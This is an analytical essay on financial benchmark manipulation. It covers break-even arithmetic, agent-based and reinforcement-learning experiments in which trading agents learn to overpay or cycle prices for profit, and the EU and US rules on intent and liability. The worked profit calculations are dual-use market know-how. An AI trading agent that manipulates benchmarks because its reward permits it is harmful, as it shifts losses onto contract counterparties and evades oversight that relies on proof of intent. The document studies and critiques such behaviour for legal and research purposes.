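Many benchmarks are averages of the prices people paid, so a trader who manipulates one usually needs her orders to be filled, whereas a spoofer hopes to cancel her misleading orders before that happens. The benchmark manipulator deliberately buys at too high a price or sells at too low a price, and recovers the loss on contracts that settle at the benchmark.

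### The loss, the gain and the break-even point

Suppose a share is worth $100, and a benchmark is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of one afternoon's trades, meaning the total money paid divided by the number of shares traded. Other people trade 900 shares at $100. The manipulator buys 100 shares at $102, which costs her $200 more than they are worth. The benchmark comes out at

(900 × $100 + 100 × $102) / 1,000 = $100.20

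She also holds contracts that pay her the benchmark price on some number of shares. Her result depends on that number.

| Shares covered by her contracts | Gain on the contracts | Trading loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $100 | $200 | −$100 |
| 1,000 | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| 5,000 | $1,000 | $200 | +$800 |

She breaks even when her contracts cover 1,000 shares, the same number that traded that afternoon. In general, if she buys m shares at d dollars above their value, she loses m × d. If V shares trade in total, the benchmark rises by m × d / V, so contracts on N shares gain N × m × d / V. The gain exceeds the loss whenever N is greater than V, regardless of how many shares she buys or how much she overpays.

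Outside positions of that size are possible because the volume of contracts settled on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades used to calculate it (Zhang, 2019). A trader with a large share of the contracts can therefore hold a position larger than the total volume of those trades.

The break-even point falls if her purchases also raise the prices other people pay. If half of the other 900 shares trade at $101 instead of $100, the benchmark rises by 65 cents and she needs contracts on only 308 shares. The break-even point rises if other people trade more shares. If they trade 9,900 shares at $100 in addition to her 100, she needs contracts on 10,000.

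How far a manipulator can move the benchmark also depends on its formula. Suppose the benchmark were an average that weighted every trade equally, and the other 900 shares changed hands in nine trades of 100. The manipulator could then raise it to $101.83 by splitting her purchase into 100 trades of one share each. Under VWAP, splitting gains her nothing. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, show that VWAP is the best unbiased linear formula when the benchmark's administrator cannot detect or deter this kind of splitting. VWAP still leaves the manipulator in the first example with her $800.

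Some benchmarks have been easier to move. LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks could borrow from one another, was based on the banks' own reports, so a bank could influence it without trading. After the LIBOR scandal, reformers pressed for benchmarks based on transactions. But *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) cites alleged manipulation of transaction-based benchmarks too, including exchange rates in 2014 and the VIX, a measure of US stock-market volatility, in 2018. American and British regulators fined six banks more than $5 billion over the exchange rates.

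### One manipulator and ten other traders

Shearer and colleagues simulated a market in one asset, with an order book, ten background traders and one manipulator. The asset's underlying value fluctuates around 100,000, and each session lasts 10,000 time steps. Every trader arrives about once every 200 steps, cancels any old order and places a new one for a single unit, and is equally likely to buy or sell. No trader may be more than 10 units long or short. When the session ends, the simulator calculates the benchmark as the VWAP of all the session's trades.

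An arriving trader sees the underlying value with some error and combines this observation with earlier ones to estimate the final value. She then adds her private value for the next unit. Private values differ between traders, which gives them a reason to trade. She draws a target profit at random between 0 and 1,000 and accepts an offer already in the book if it would give her a large enough fraction of that profit. Otherwise, she posts her own offer at a price that would earn the full target.

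The manipulator follows the same rules, but its total surplus is its trading surplus plus its benchmark position times the benchmark. The position is either 40 or −40, so each one-point rise in the benchmark raises or lowers its total surplus by 40 points. The manipulator adds a fixed offset to the price of every order to raise the benchmark, or subtracts the offset to lower it. The researchers offered it offsets of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000.

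The researchers chose among strategies by empirical game-theoretic analysis, which simulates combinations of strategies, records the average payoffs and looks for an equilibrium, a combination in which no trader would gain by switching alone. They simulated each combination at least 50,000 times and, to save computation, used a standard approximation that reduced the ten background traders to three. They analyzed three markets, ranging from one with a stable value that traders observe very poorly to one with a volatile value that they observe almost exactly. In every market they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator used the offset of 2,500.

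The manipulator did not choose the largest offset, and the rules may explain why. A manipulator that wants a high benchmark also asks for a higher price when it sells. Each sale then brings in more money and raises the average, but it makes fewer sales. With an offset of 5,000, it would probably lose most of its sales.

Suppose a manipulator in such a market values another unit at 100,400. It would bid 99,800 if it weren't manipulating, but with the offset it bids 102,300. A background trader who values her unit at 101,500 sells to it at that price. If the session has 40 trades and the other 39 average 100,000, this trade raises the benchmark by 57.5, which is worth 2,300 to a manipulator with a position of 40.

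| | From the trade | From the contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | −1,900 | +2,300 | +400 |
| Background trader | +800 | 0 | +800 |
| Other side of the contracts | 0 | −2,300 | −2,300 |
| Everyone | −1,100 | 0 | −1,100 |

In the simulations too, manipulation lowered the manipulator's surplus from trading but raised its total surplus. The background traders gained because the manipulator traded with them at prices that favoured them. The combined surplus from trading fell, since units went to a buyer who valued them less than the seller did.

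Shearer and colleagues also argue that the manipulator gains more than the background traders, but its net gain can be smaller than theirs. In equilibrium, the manipulator's contracts must bring in more than its trading loses, but not necessarily twice as much. In the example above, the background trader gains twice what the manipulator does.

The losses fall on those on the other side of the contracts, who may never trade in this market. Economists call such harm an externality, because it falls on people whose interests don't enter the decision-maker's objective. Having the losses fall elsewhere also makes the manipulation harder to stop. The order-book traders whom Byrd's spoofing agent exploited had a reason to change their behaviour because they were losing money, but the background traders here would lose by refusing to deal with the manipulator.

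The benchmark's administrator may not have much reason to act either. Shearer and colleagues note that once contracts refer to a benchmark, others adopt it because it is already in use, so a poor benchmark can survive. Many benchmarks are also by-products of other business. LIBOR began as a reference for banks' own lending and was later used to settle contracts in an enormous market for interest-rate derivatives, but the banks that supplied the figures earned no direct revenue from it.

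### Does the reward build in the result?

In the 2019 simulations, the designers wrote the distorted orders into the manipulator's strategy rather than having it learn them, and the search for an equilibrium chose only the size of the distortion. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning and kept the same simple kind of background trader. They report that, as in 2019, the manipulator lost money in the market but gained more on the benchmark, the traders as a group came out ahead, and the surplus from trading alone fell.

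An agent rewarded for its trading profit plus its benchmark position has a reason to move the benchmark, and a competent learner will do so if the gain exceeds the trading loss. The designers set the size of that gain when they choose the position. A position of 40 is four times the most that anyone in the 2019 market could hold in the asset itself. With a position of 1, distorted orders would have brought in one-fortieth as much for the same trading loss, and honest trading might well have been the better strategy. Since the 2019 simulations used only positions of 40 and −40, they do not show how large a position must be for manipulation to become profitable.

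The reward therefore builds in the incentive to manipulate, but the agent still learns the strategy itself, provided it can also choose honest prices and has to discover that bad ones move the average. The reward is also realistic, because a firm that holds contracts and measures its combined profit would create the same incentive without anyone thinking about manipulation. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* uses a less realistic reward. It rewards an agent directly for following price momentum, but a firm has no use for momentum trading that loses money overall.

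A harder test would start the agent with no contracts and let it trade them. If it learned to buy contracts first and then push up the benchmark, it would have created its own incentive to manipulate and built the scheme from ordinary trades, as Byrd's agent did with spoofing.

An agent with no contracts provides a useful control. Researchers could train it alongside one with a position of 40 and one with −40, and run all three in the same market with the same random numbers. If the agent with 40 overpays, the agent with −40 sells for too little and the agent with none does neither, the contracts explain the difference. A court deciding why a program bought shares would also want to know whether its contracts explain the purchases.

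### Effect in the EU, purpose in the United States

The EU's main rule defines manipulation largely by effect. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation (2014) covers trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and those that secure, or are likely to secure, an abnormal or artificial price. Neither test includes the trader's intent, but she has a defence if she can show that she had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts.

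The same article has a separate provision on benchmarks. Someone who submits a false figure breaches it only if they knew, or ought to have known, that the figure was false. But the provision also prohibits any other behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark, and for this it does not require knowledge. An agent that learned to overpay during the benchmark period could therefore put its firm in breach even if nobody there had foreseen it. Intent matters more in EU criminal law. Directive 2014/57/EU requires member states to make market manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional.

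American law gives purpose a larger role. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a series of trades that raises or lowers a security's price for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell it. This provision suits pump-and-dump schemes but fits benchmark manipulation poorly, because a benchmark manipulator doesn't need others to follow her trades. Section 10(b) bans manipulative and deceptive devices more broadly, but the Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that private claims under it require an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud.

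The Commodity Exchange Act, enforced by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), governs futures and swaps. The Act prohibits spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. It also prohibits trading that shows "intentional or reckless disregard for the orderly execution of transactions during the closing period", which is when many settlement prices are set. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 also covers reckless use of a manipulative device. Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, but proving it still requires evidence about the trader's state of mind.

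For the older offence of price manipulation, courts require proof that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the trader caused the artificial price and specifically intended to do so. In *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), a federal court applied this test to a benchmark. The trading firm DRW held interest-rate futures and bid for more of them during the period that determined their settlement price. Its bids raised that price, which increased the value of the futures it held. The court still ruled for DRW, because the CFTC had not proved that the price was artificial or that the firm had intended to make it artificial. DRW was willing to buy at the prices it bid and expected to profit from doing so.

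That defence would not work for the manipulator designed by Shearer and colleagues. It bids 102,300 for a unit that its program values at 100,400, and anyone with the code can compare the two numbers. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may not contain two separate numbers to compare, because its estimate of the return from an action combines the value of the unit with the gain on the benchmark.

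Ashton (2021) writes in *What criminal and civil law tell us about safe RL* that a lawful buyer may expect the price to rise, but she must believe that it will rise for reasons other than her own buying. Q-learning does not distinguish between these causes. Ashton adds that, because most attempts at manipulation fail, the law also prohibits trading with the intention of altering a price.

One answer is to infer purpose from behaviour. If an agent stops overpaying once its contracts are removed, we can reasonably say that it was overpaying for the sake of the contracts. This inference works even when nobody can interpret the program's inner calculations. But it establishes the program's purpose, whereas the American rules concern the state of mind of a person or a firm, so a court would still have to decide whose purpose it was.

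### Designer, deployer or supervisor

The designer chose the agent's reward and actions, and may have been in the best position to see what it could learn. If she included benchmark contracts in the reward and let the agent trade in the benchmark period, a court might call her reckless. Published experiments strengthen that case, because a professional can no longer say that nobody had foreseen the behaviour. But manipulation is worthwhile only because of the contracts, and a software supplier may sell a general profit-maximising agent without knowing which contracts its customer will hold.

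The deployer, usually a trading firm, knows which contracts it holds, receives the profit and can switch the agent off. EU law already gives it duties that apply before any manipulation occurs. Article 17 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (2014) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective controls to ensure that their systems cannot be used for any purpose contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation. A regulator can therefore act against a firm for poor controls without proving intent.

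A supervisor is the employee who monitors the agent or approves its use. The Market Abuse Regulation covers individuals who take part in a firm's decision to carry out manipulative trading, so a supervisor who sees the pattern and lets it continue may be liable. A supervisor who could not have seen it is harder to blame, because a purchase of 100 shares at $102 looks like any other expensive purchase to someone who doesn't know about the contracts covering 5,000 shares elsewhere in the firm.

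Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that opaque learning algorithms can undermine market-abuse laws that rely on proof of intent and causation. They call for legal reform and set out principles to guide it. Strict liability would do the most to remove the problem of intent, because the deployer would be liable for its agent's manipulation even if the deployer had been careful and did not know what the agent was doing.

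The case for strict liability is that an intent requirement gives firms a reason not to examine their agents. A firm that finds manipulation has to stop it or become knowingly responsible, while a firm that never looks can keep the profit and deny any intent. If firms had to pay whether or not they knew, they would have a reason to look. As with fines for spoofing, the payment would have to be large enough to account for the chance that the manipulation goes undetected.

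Strict liability removes the question of intent without supplying another way to tell manipulation from honest trading. Suppose a pension fund has contracts on 5,000 shares that are about to settle, and wants to own the shares instead. It buys 5,000 shares steadily through the benchmark period and pushes the benchmark up by a dollar. It gains $5,000 on its contracts but pays about $5,000 more for its shares, so it has nothing to gain from the movement. The manipulator in the first example made $800 by moving the benchmark only 20 cents, so a rule based only on the effect on price would catch the fund before the manipulator.

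Firms might also respond by staying out of the market while a benchmark is being set. If the volume fell from 1,000 shares to 500, the break-even point would also fall, so traders with smaller outside positions could profit from manipulation. A small firm may be unable to pay the penalty, which weakens the deterrent.

A narrower rule could avoid some of these problems by making the deployer liable unless it had tested the agent properly. The test with and without contracts would suit this purpose, since it distinguishes the fund from the manipulator by whether the outside position changes how the agent trades and whether the agent profits from the change. The test requires no theory of machine intent, but it does need a simulator in which prices respond realistically. A firm could pass by choosing a simulator with unusually heavy trading in the benchmark period, which could make manipulation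 look unprofitable, so regulators would need some influence over how firms test.

### What regulators proposed in 2026

In 2026 the Bank of England moved towards new rules for autonomous agents, though mainly because of the risk that many would act alike. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that she expected AI agents to devise and execute trading strategies. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, she thought firms were so far using autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

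Breeden said that the existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents, and that it was unrealistic to expect a human to check everything such agents do. This is a problem for any liability system that relies on a supervisor. She suggested that firms might need more sophisticated governance and accountability, but did not say who should answer for a strategy that an agent had learned.

According to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, the speech was a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing framework was sufficient. In January, Members of Parliament had criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for waiting to see what happened. In June, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, called for tighter safeguards around AI agents.

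The Bank was considering a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. This would do little to prevent benchmark manipulation. The manipulator in the first example moved the price average by 0.2%, far too little to justify halting a market, and her profit came from contracts that might settle elsewhere.

The Bank was also working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many traders buy or sell together. The same approach could test for manipulation if the simulated agents held contracts whose payoffs depended on the prices they were moving.

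Breeden described a form of the misalignment problem in which agents' objectives could drift away from their original goals or from those of public policy. The agents in the benchmark experiments departed only from the goals of public policy. Their objective was total profit throughout, and they manipulated the benchmark because that increased it. Monitoring for a change in objective would not have detected anything wrong.

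In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, the Committee's own assessment examined what could happen when several AI agents respond to similar information or interact across different institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). A single agent can move a benchmark to benefit its own firm's contracts without either condition, so a regulator concerned mainly with herding could miss it.

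## Credit assignment: tying a cost now to a gain later

A trader who overpays to lift a benchmark loses money on every purchase and recovers it only when her contracts settle. She buys because she expects that later gain, but an agent that learns from rewards has to discover that the expensive purchases produced it. This is the problem of credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The problem is difficult in markets because the gain comes late and prices also move at random and in response to other traders.

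### When the cost comes first

Suppose a manipulation has three steps. The agent overpays for stock (a reward of −1), waits while other traders follow (0), and then sells (+3). At any point it can stop instead, for a further reward of 0. There is no discounting, the learning rate is 0.5, and every Q-value starts at 0. The table gives the Q-values after each completed attempt.

| Completed attempts | Overpay (−1) | Wait (0) | Sell (+3) |
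|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 2.06 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 2.44 | 2.91 |

The first attempt earned 2 in total but lowered the entry for overpaying to −0.5, because the agent still valued waiting at 0. The second attempt lowered the entry further. The gain moved back one step per attempt, so it reached the first step on the third attempt and outweighed the cost only on the fifth.

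An agent that only followed its estimates would never make the second attempt, because stopping looks better than overpaying, so it has to explore. Suppose it takes each step with probability 0.02 when that step doesn't look best, and stops when two actions look equally good. It then completes the chain with probability 0.02³, or eight times in a million sessions, so the first success takes 125,000 sessions on average. In that time the agent overpays about 2,500 times and nearly always stops there, which drives the entry close to −1.

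Progress is much faster after the first success. Selling then has a positive value, so the agent needs only two exploratory steps, which takes about 2,500 sessions. After that it needs only one, which takes about 50 sessions per attempt. Five completed attempts are still enough, even starting from −1. About 98% of the waiting therefore comes before the first success. Pignatelli and colleagues also distinguish exploration, which must first find a successful sequence, from credit assignment, which can then learn from it. They say it is an open question how many successes a method needs.

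Trading agents often have better odds than this. Selling stock after its price has risen is an ordinary trade, so an agent may already have learned the value of doing so from days when the price rose on news. Exploration rates also differ. Byrd's agent chose among six actions at random, and if it rated them equally at first, any particular sequence of three would come up once in 216 tries on average.

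### Telling price impact from luck

In the market simulated by Tsaknaki and colleagues, buying one unit permanently raises the price by 0.0001. At the lowest of their three noise levels, the random price change at each step has a standard deviation of 0.002, 20 times as large. An agent would need about 1,600 such purchases to estimate the effect with a standard error half its size. At the highest noise level, it would need about 113,000. Their training runs consist of 500 sessions of 21 steps, or 10,500 steps in all.

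Noise also makes an agent less likely to learn strategies that start with a cost. If a manipulation happens to pay unusually well the first time, the agent repeats it and soon corrects its overestimate of the profit, but if the first attempt happens to fail, the agent stops trying it and its underestimate can persist.

A reward that arrives only at the end of a session is even harder to trace to its cause. *SpikeCredit* (2026) points out that many step-by-step explanations fit the same final outcome. A session's profit might come from the early purchases, the timing of the sale or good news.

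One approach is to subtract the part of the outcome that the agent could not have influenced. Pignatelli and colleagues describe one such measure, the counterfactual advantage, which separates an action's contribution from luck by using information about the future that does not depend on the action. Suppose an agent buys a bank's shares and they rise by 30 cents, while the shares of similar banks rise by 28. Only about two cents of the rise plausibly came from the purchase. But if buying one bank's shares also moves the others, as cross-impact between assets implies, the correction removes some of the agent's real effect too.

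### When other agents move the price

When several agents learn in the same market, each must also learn which of them produced a reward. Averaging over more data may not help, because the agents' actions can coincide.

Suppose two agents each hold stock. Either can push the price up by buying more. This costs the buyer a net 6 once it has sold the extra stock, and raises the value of each agent's original holding by 5. The table gives one agent's reward.

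| | Other agent buys | Other agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent buys | +4 | −1 |
| Agent does nothing | +5 | 0 |

Buying lowers this agent's payoff by 1, whatever the other agent does. But suppose both agents follow the same signal, such as a recent rise in the price, so that they always buy together or not at all. The agent then receives only the +4 and the 0, and estimates that buying is worth 4. More observations of the same kind would not correct this estimate. The agent can learn the effect of its own buying only if it sometimes departs from the signal while the other agent follows it.

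The designers of a simulator can measure that effect directly by running the same session with and without one agent's purchase. They then reward the agent for the difference, which here is 4 − 5 = −1. With accurate credit, each agent would stop buying and the joint price push would end. Poor credit assignment can therefore sustain manipulation by a group even when no member has a reason to take part.

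The estimates can also become outdated. If the other agent changes its policy and stops buying, a purchase that used to bring +4 now brings −1, although neither the market's rules nor the first agent's behaviour has changed.

### Carrying credit further back

A multi-step return speeds up learning by counting several actual rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × max Q(sₙ₊₁, a)

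Here r₁ is the reward for the action whose value the agent is updating, n is the number of rewards counted, and sₙ₊₁ is the state the agent reaches after those rewards. Ordinary Q-learning uses n = 1. With n = 3, the return for overpaying in the chain above is −1 + 0 + 3 = 2, so one completed attempt raises the entry for overpaying from 0 to 1. Even if failed attempts had already lowered that entry to −1, one success would raise it to 0.5.

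Eligibility traces are a compromise between learning from one step and learning from the whole session. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* describe them as "a short-term, fading memory". Each entry in the table has a trace that rises by 1 when the agent takes that action, then shrinks by a factor γλ at every step, where λ is between 0 and 1. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the agent corrects every entry in proportion to its trace. With λ = 0.8, the trace of the first step has shrunk to 0.64 by the time of the sale. The agent first lowers the entry for overpaying by 0.5, then raises it by 0.5 × 3 × 0.64 = 0.96, leaving it at 0.46 after one attempt.

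*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that the benefit fades with distance. If an agent buys for 20 steps and then sells, the trace of the first purchase has shrunk by the sale to about 1% of its original size when λ = 0.8, or 36% when λ = 0.95. The purchases nearest the sale get the most credit, whether or not they raised the price most. One common version of traces for Q-learning also erases them after every exploratory action, so it could not carry the gain back along a chain of exploratory steps.

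Longer returns are noisier because they add up random price movements over more steps. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes a late reward as a weak and highly variable signal for early decisions. Bista's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists trusting whole-session estimates too early as a common pitfall. A longer return also depends on what the agent did next. If the agent buys stock and then, while exploring, holds it until the price falls, part of the loss is attributed to the purchase.

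A planning agent uses a model of the market to predict the consequences of its actions. It might have learned from separate experiences that buying lifts the price, that trend-followers then join in, and that selling at a higher price makes a profit. It can combine these facts to calculate −1 + 0 + 3 before it has ever completed the sequence. In the simulations reported by Goldstein, only agents with some ability to plan ahead learned to push prices together. But errors in the model lead to bad plans, as in the experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues.

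### Rewards that remove the delay

Designers can avoid much of the credit-assignment problem by rewarding the agent sooner. Suppose an agent holds 100 shares priced at 10.00 and buys 10 more at 10.05, which lifts the price to 10.10. Under a mark-to-market reward, it gains 100 × 0.10 = 10.00 on its original shares and 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 on the new ones, so it receives a reward of 10.50 before selling anything.

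Suppose ten steps later it sells all 110 shares, and its own selling lowers its average sale price to 10.00. It has lost 50 cents overall. The table compares the mark-to-market reward with a reward given at the end, equal to the cash gain or loss.

| | On buying | On selling | Sum | Sum discounted at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-to-market | +10.50 | −11.00 | −0.50 | +0.55 |
| Cash at the end | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

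The undiscounted sums are equal because every valuation except the first and last is added once and subtracted once. *Reinforcement Learning and Deep Stochastic Optimal Control for Final Quadratic Hedging* (2024) uses the same cancellation to show that adding a reference value at each step doesn't change the total. Discounting breaks the equality. Even a discount factor of 0.99 per step makes a losing round trip look profitable, because the paper gain comes ten steps before the loss. Designers can restore the equality by discounting each new valuation before they subtract the old one. The loss never enters the reward if the session ends before the agent has to sell.

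Mark-to-market rewards are popular for good reasons. Much of the evidence comes from hedging, in which a trader who has sold an option holds the underlying asset to offset changes in the option's value. *Option Hedging with Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a mark-to-market reward partly because the agent learns faster when it doesn't have to work out the option's price. *Hedging using reinforcement learning* (2020) goes further by treating each decision as a separate problem with an immediate reward. According to the paper, Q-learning needs more data and trains less stably than this simpler method. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses mark-to-market rewards for executing large orders, rewarding the agent for its profit or loss in each period.

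A manipulator can do much more to inflate the valuations in its reward than a hedger whose trades barely move the price. In the example, even an agent that ignored all later rewards would learn to buy, because the purchase brings an immediate reward of 10.50. Making an agent short-sighted therefore doesn't prevent it from learning to push up prices if its reward is mark-to-market.

Basing the reward only on the final cash result removes these false gains but restores the delay. *Hedging with Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its agent zero reward until the option expires, then uses λ-weighted returns to carry the final result back to earlier decisions. Another method applies the whole result to every decision in the session. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies this as Monte Carlo credit assignment. This avoids passing value back one step at a time,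 but it gives every decision the same credit, which reflects both skill and luck.

### A learned round trip

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn a profitable round trip from limited data. Their market has concave permanent impact, so profitable round trips exist. Each session has 21 steps, and the agent must end it with no stock. At each step, the agent observes the time, its holding and the price, and may trade up to 15 units. It trained for 500 sessions using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method, with a discount factor of 0.99.

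The competing method fits a model to 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each split into 21 equal trades. It estimates the strength and exponent of the permanent impact and the strength of the temporary impact. A numerical optimiser then calculates the best round trip from those estimates. This method has the advantage of starting from the correct form of the equations. Two benchmarks also use the true parameters. One is the best plan with a single buying speed and a single selling speed, and the other is the best plan the optimiser found without that restriction.

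The researchers ran each strategy in 1,000 new sessions. They repeated the fitted-model procedure 100 times because its results depended heavily on the estimation sample. The highest volatility, 0.0168, is based on Microsoft's share price in April 2018, and the other two are much lower. The table shows average final cash, with standard deviations in brackets, both in ten-thousandths.

| Strategy | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.0030 | Volatility 0.0020 |
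|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed plan, true parameters | 32 (1,442) | 14 (257) | 13 (171) |
| Unrestricted plan, true parameters | 48 (2,805) | 25 (501) | 23 (334) |
| Fitted model, 500 orders | −5,942 (15,924) | −2,562 (1,978) | −1,071 (852) |
| Fitted model, 5,000 orders | −4,082 (12,400) | 1 (561) | 13 (349) |
| DDPG, 500 sessions | 11 (434) | 5 (77) | 5 (51) |

With equal amounts of data, DDPG did far better than the fitted model at every level. At the middle level, it also beat the model fitted to ten times as much data, but at the lowest it earned less than half as much as that model. DDPG's average profit was statistically significant at the middle level (p = 0.010) and the lowest (p = 0.001), but not at the highest (p = 0.400). The average profits of both plans based on the true parameters were significant by the 5% standard only at the lowest level.

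The fitted model lost so much because estimation errors can lead to enormous trades. For the two-speed plan, the best purchase size depends on the ratio of permanent to temporary impact, raised to the power 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the exponent of the permanent impact. With the true δ of 0.1, doubling the estimated ratio roughly doubles the purchases. With a δ of 0.79, the average estimate from 500 orders at the middle level, doubling the ratio multiplies the purchases by 27. Limiting trades to well below 15 units per step might have prevented most of the losses without any reinforcement learning.

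Tsaknaki and colleagues also report a significant profit at the middle level for the model fitted to 5,000 orders. The evidence is weak, because the test rejected the hypothesis of zero profit in only 5% of the model's 100 repetitions, about as often as a 5% test would by chance.

### How many test runs would reveal the profit

If a strategy has an average profit m and a standard deviation s, the standard error after n sessions is s/√n. For the average to lie 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for significance, a researcher needs about

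n = (1.96 × s/m)²

Using the averages and standard deviations in the table gives these numbers of test sessions:

| Volatility | DDPG | Two-speed plan | Unrestricted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 6,000 | 7,800 | 13,100 |
| 0.0030 | 910 | 1,300 | 1,540 |
| 0.0020 | 400 | 660 | 810 |

With 1,000 sessions, only DDPG passes at the middle level, and all three pass at the lowest. These results match the significance tests. DDPG passes more easily because its results vary less relative to their average, even though it earns less than half as much as the two-speed plan.

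The figure of 6,000 sessions is probably much too low. DDPG's average of 11 at the highest volatility has a standard error of about 14, so it could easily be luck. If the true average is 5, as at the other volatility levels, the test needs about 29,000 sessions to have a 50% chance of detecting the profit, and twice as many for an 80% chance. Running 29,000 sessions one after another would take about 45 years, because Tsaknaki and colleagues scaled this volatility to an order lasting 0.39 of a trading day.

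These requirements must be met to prove that the strategy makes money, but the agent can carry it out without meeting them. A firm or regulator that looked only at profits would have little chance of noticing the strategy.

### What the reward paid for

Tsaknaki and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can find existing opportunities for manipulation directly from data, sometimes more efficiently than a correct model with estimated parameters. They do not argue that it creates manipulation where none exists. The test results support their claim to the extent that the trained agent made money on average at the two lower volatilities. It is less clear whether the agent learned to accept an early cost for a later gain. This doubt comes from a close reading of the paper's formulas and does not appear in the paper.

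When an agent buys v units, its cash flow should be −v × (price + κv), where κ is the strength of the temporary impact. Equation 11, the training reward, is instead

rₜ = Sₜvₜ − κvₜ²

The temporary cost has the right sign, but the price term rewards the agent for buying. Algorithm 1, the paper's listing of the training procedure, uses the previous price in place of Sₜ but gives the price term the same sign. It also contains no closing trade, although the paper elsewhere describes a forced sale at the last step, so it is unclear whether the agent receives a reward for that sale.

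If selling brings no negative reward, early purchases are rewarded immediately and the agent has no delayed gain to connect them with. If selling does bring a negative reward, discounting still favours buying early. The paper takes the volatility from Microsoft's percentage returns and uses it as an absolute price change, which suggests a starting price near 1. A unit bought at the first step then brings a reward of about 1, and selling it 20 steps later brings about −1, which discounting shrinks to −0.82. For purchases of the size the agent seems to have made, this gain from discounting is about 200 times the real trading profit. Without discounting, buying and then selling at a profit would bring a negative total reward.

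The direction of the trades fits this explanation. A strategy and its mirror image, with every purchase replaced by an equal sale, produce the same final cash (Appendix C). Profit alone therefore gives an agent no reason to buy first, but across four training runs the agents settled on doing so. Reversing the sign of the price term (Appendix E) brought the reward close to the true cash flow, and the agent then sold first, in trades of about the same size. Tsaknaki and colleagues also attribute the preference for buying to the immediate reward.

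The forced sale also makes the task easier. In the three-step chain, having to discover the sale reduced the chance of success from 400 in a million to eight in a million. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025), an environment for training several agents in one market, instead penalizes its agent for any part of a required purchase left unfilled at the end, so the agent has to learn for itself how to finish.

The size of the trades is harder to explain. DDPG's standard deviation is about 2.6 times the volatility at all three levels. An agent that bought evenly for 20 steps would produce this ratio with purchases of about 0.048 units, for an expected profit of about 0.00045, close to the reported 0.0005. But with a price near 1, much larger purchases would earn a higher reward under the printed formula, even though they would lose money. Perhaps the code differs from the formula, or training ended before the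 agent learned to make those purchases. The agent may also have learned to limit the cost of its final sale, which would be real credit assignment.

The constant ratio suggests that the agent traded almost the same way at every noise level. If so, the experiment shows that noise made the profit hard to detect during testing, but not that it prevented the agent from learning.

A clearer test would reward the agent with its actual cash flow, including the closing trade, without discounting. It would also train the agent in a market with linear impact, where every round trip loses money on average with these constants. An agent that still bought for 20 steps in that market would not be doing so for profit.

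### An agent scored only on the final result

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained a small neural network by an evolutionary method that, like Mizuta's genetic algorithm, scores each strategy as a whole instead of rewarding each step. The network traded for 2,000 simulated days among 20,000 small investors who tended to follow recent price movements, and its score depended on its total return at the end.

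The network learned to manipulate the price in cycles of about 222 days. It bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, sold gradually for 130 days, and waited 28 days before starting again. It earned 37.7% on average over 20 test runs, while a buy-and-hold strategy lost 33.4%.

The original score included a bonus for completing cycles, which might have caused the result. Zhou and colleagues retrained the network without the bonus, and it still completed 6 to 11 cycles, while its realised profit rose from 43% to 51%. They had also designed the market so that simultaneous buying and selling raises the price. When they removed this effect without retraining the network, it completed fewer cycles but earned slightly more. These results are better evidence than the DDPG experiment that an agent can learn to bear an early cost for a later gain,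 because no step-by-step reward favoured the early purchases.

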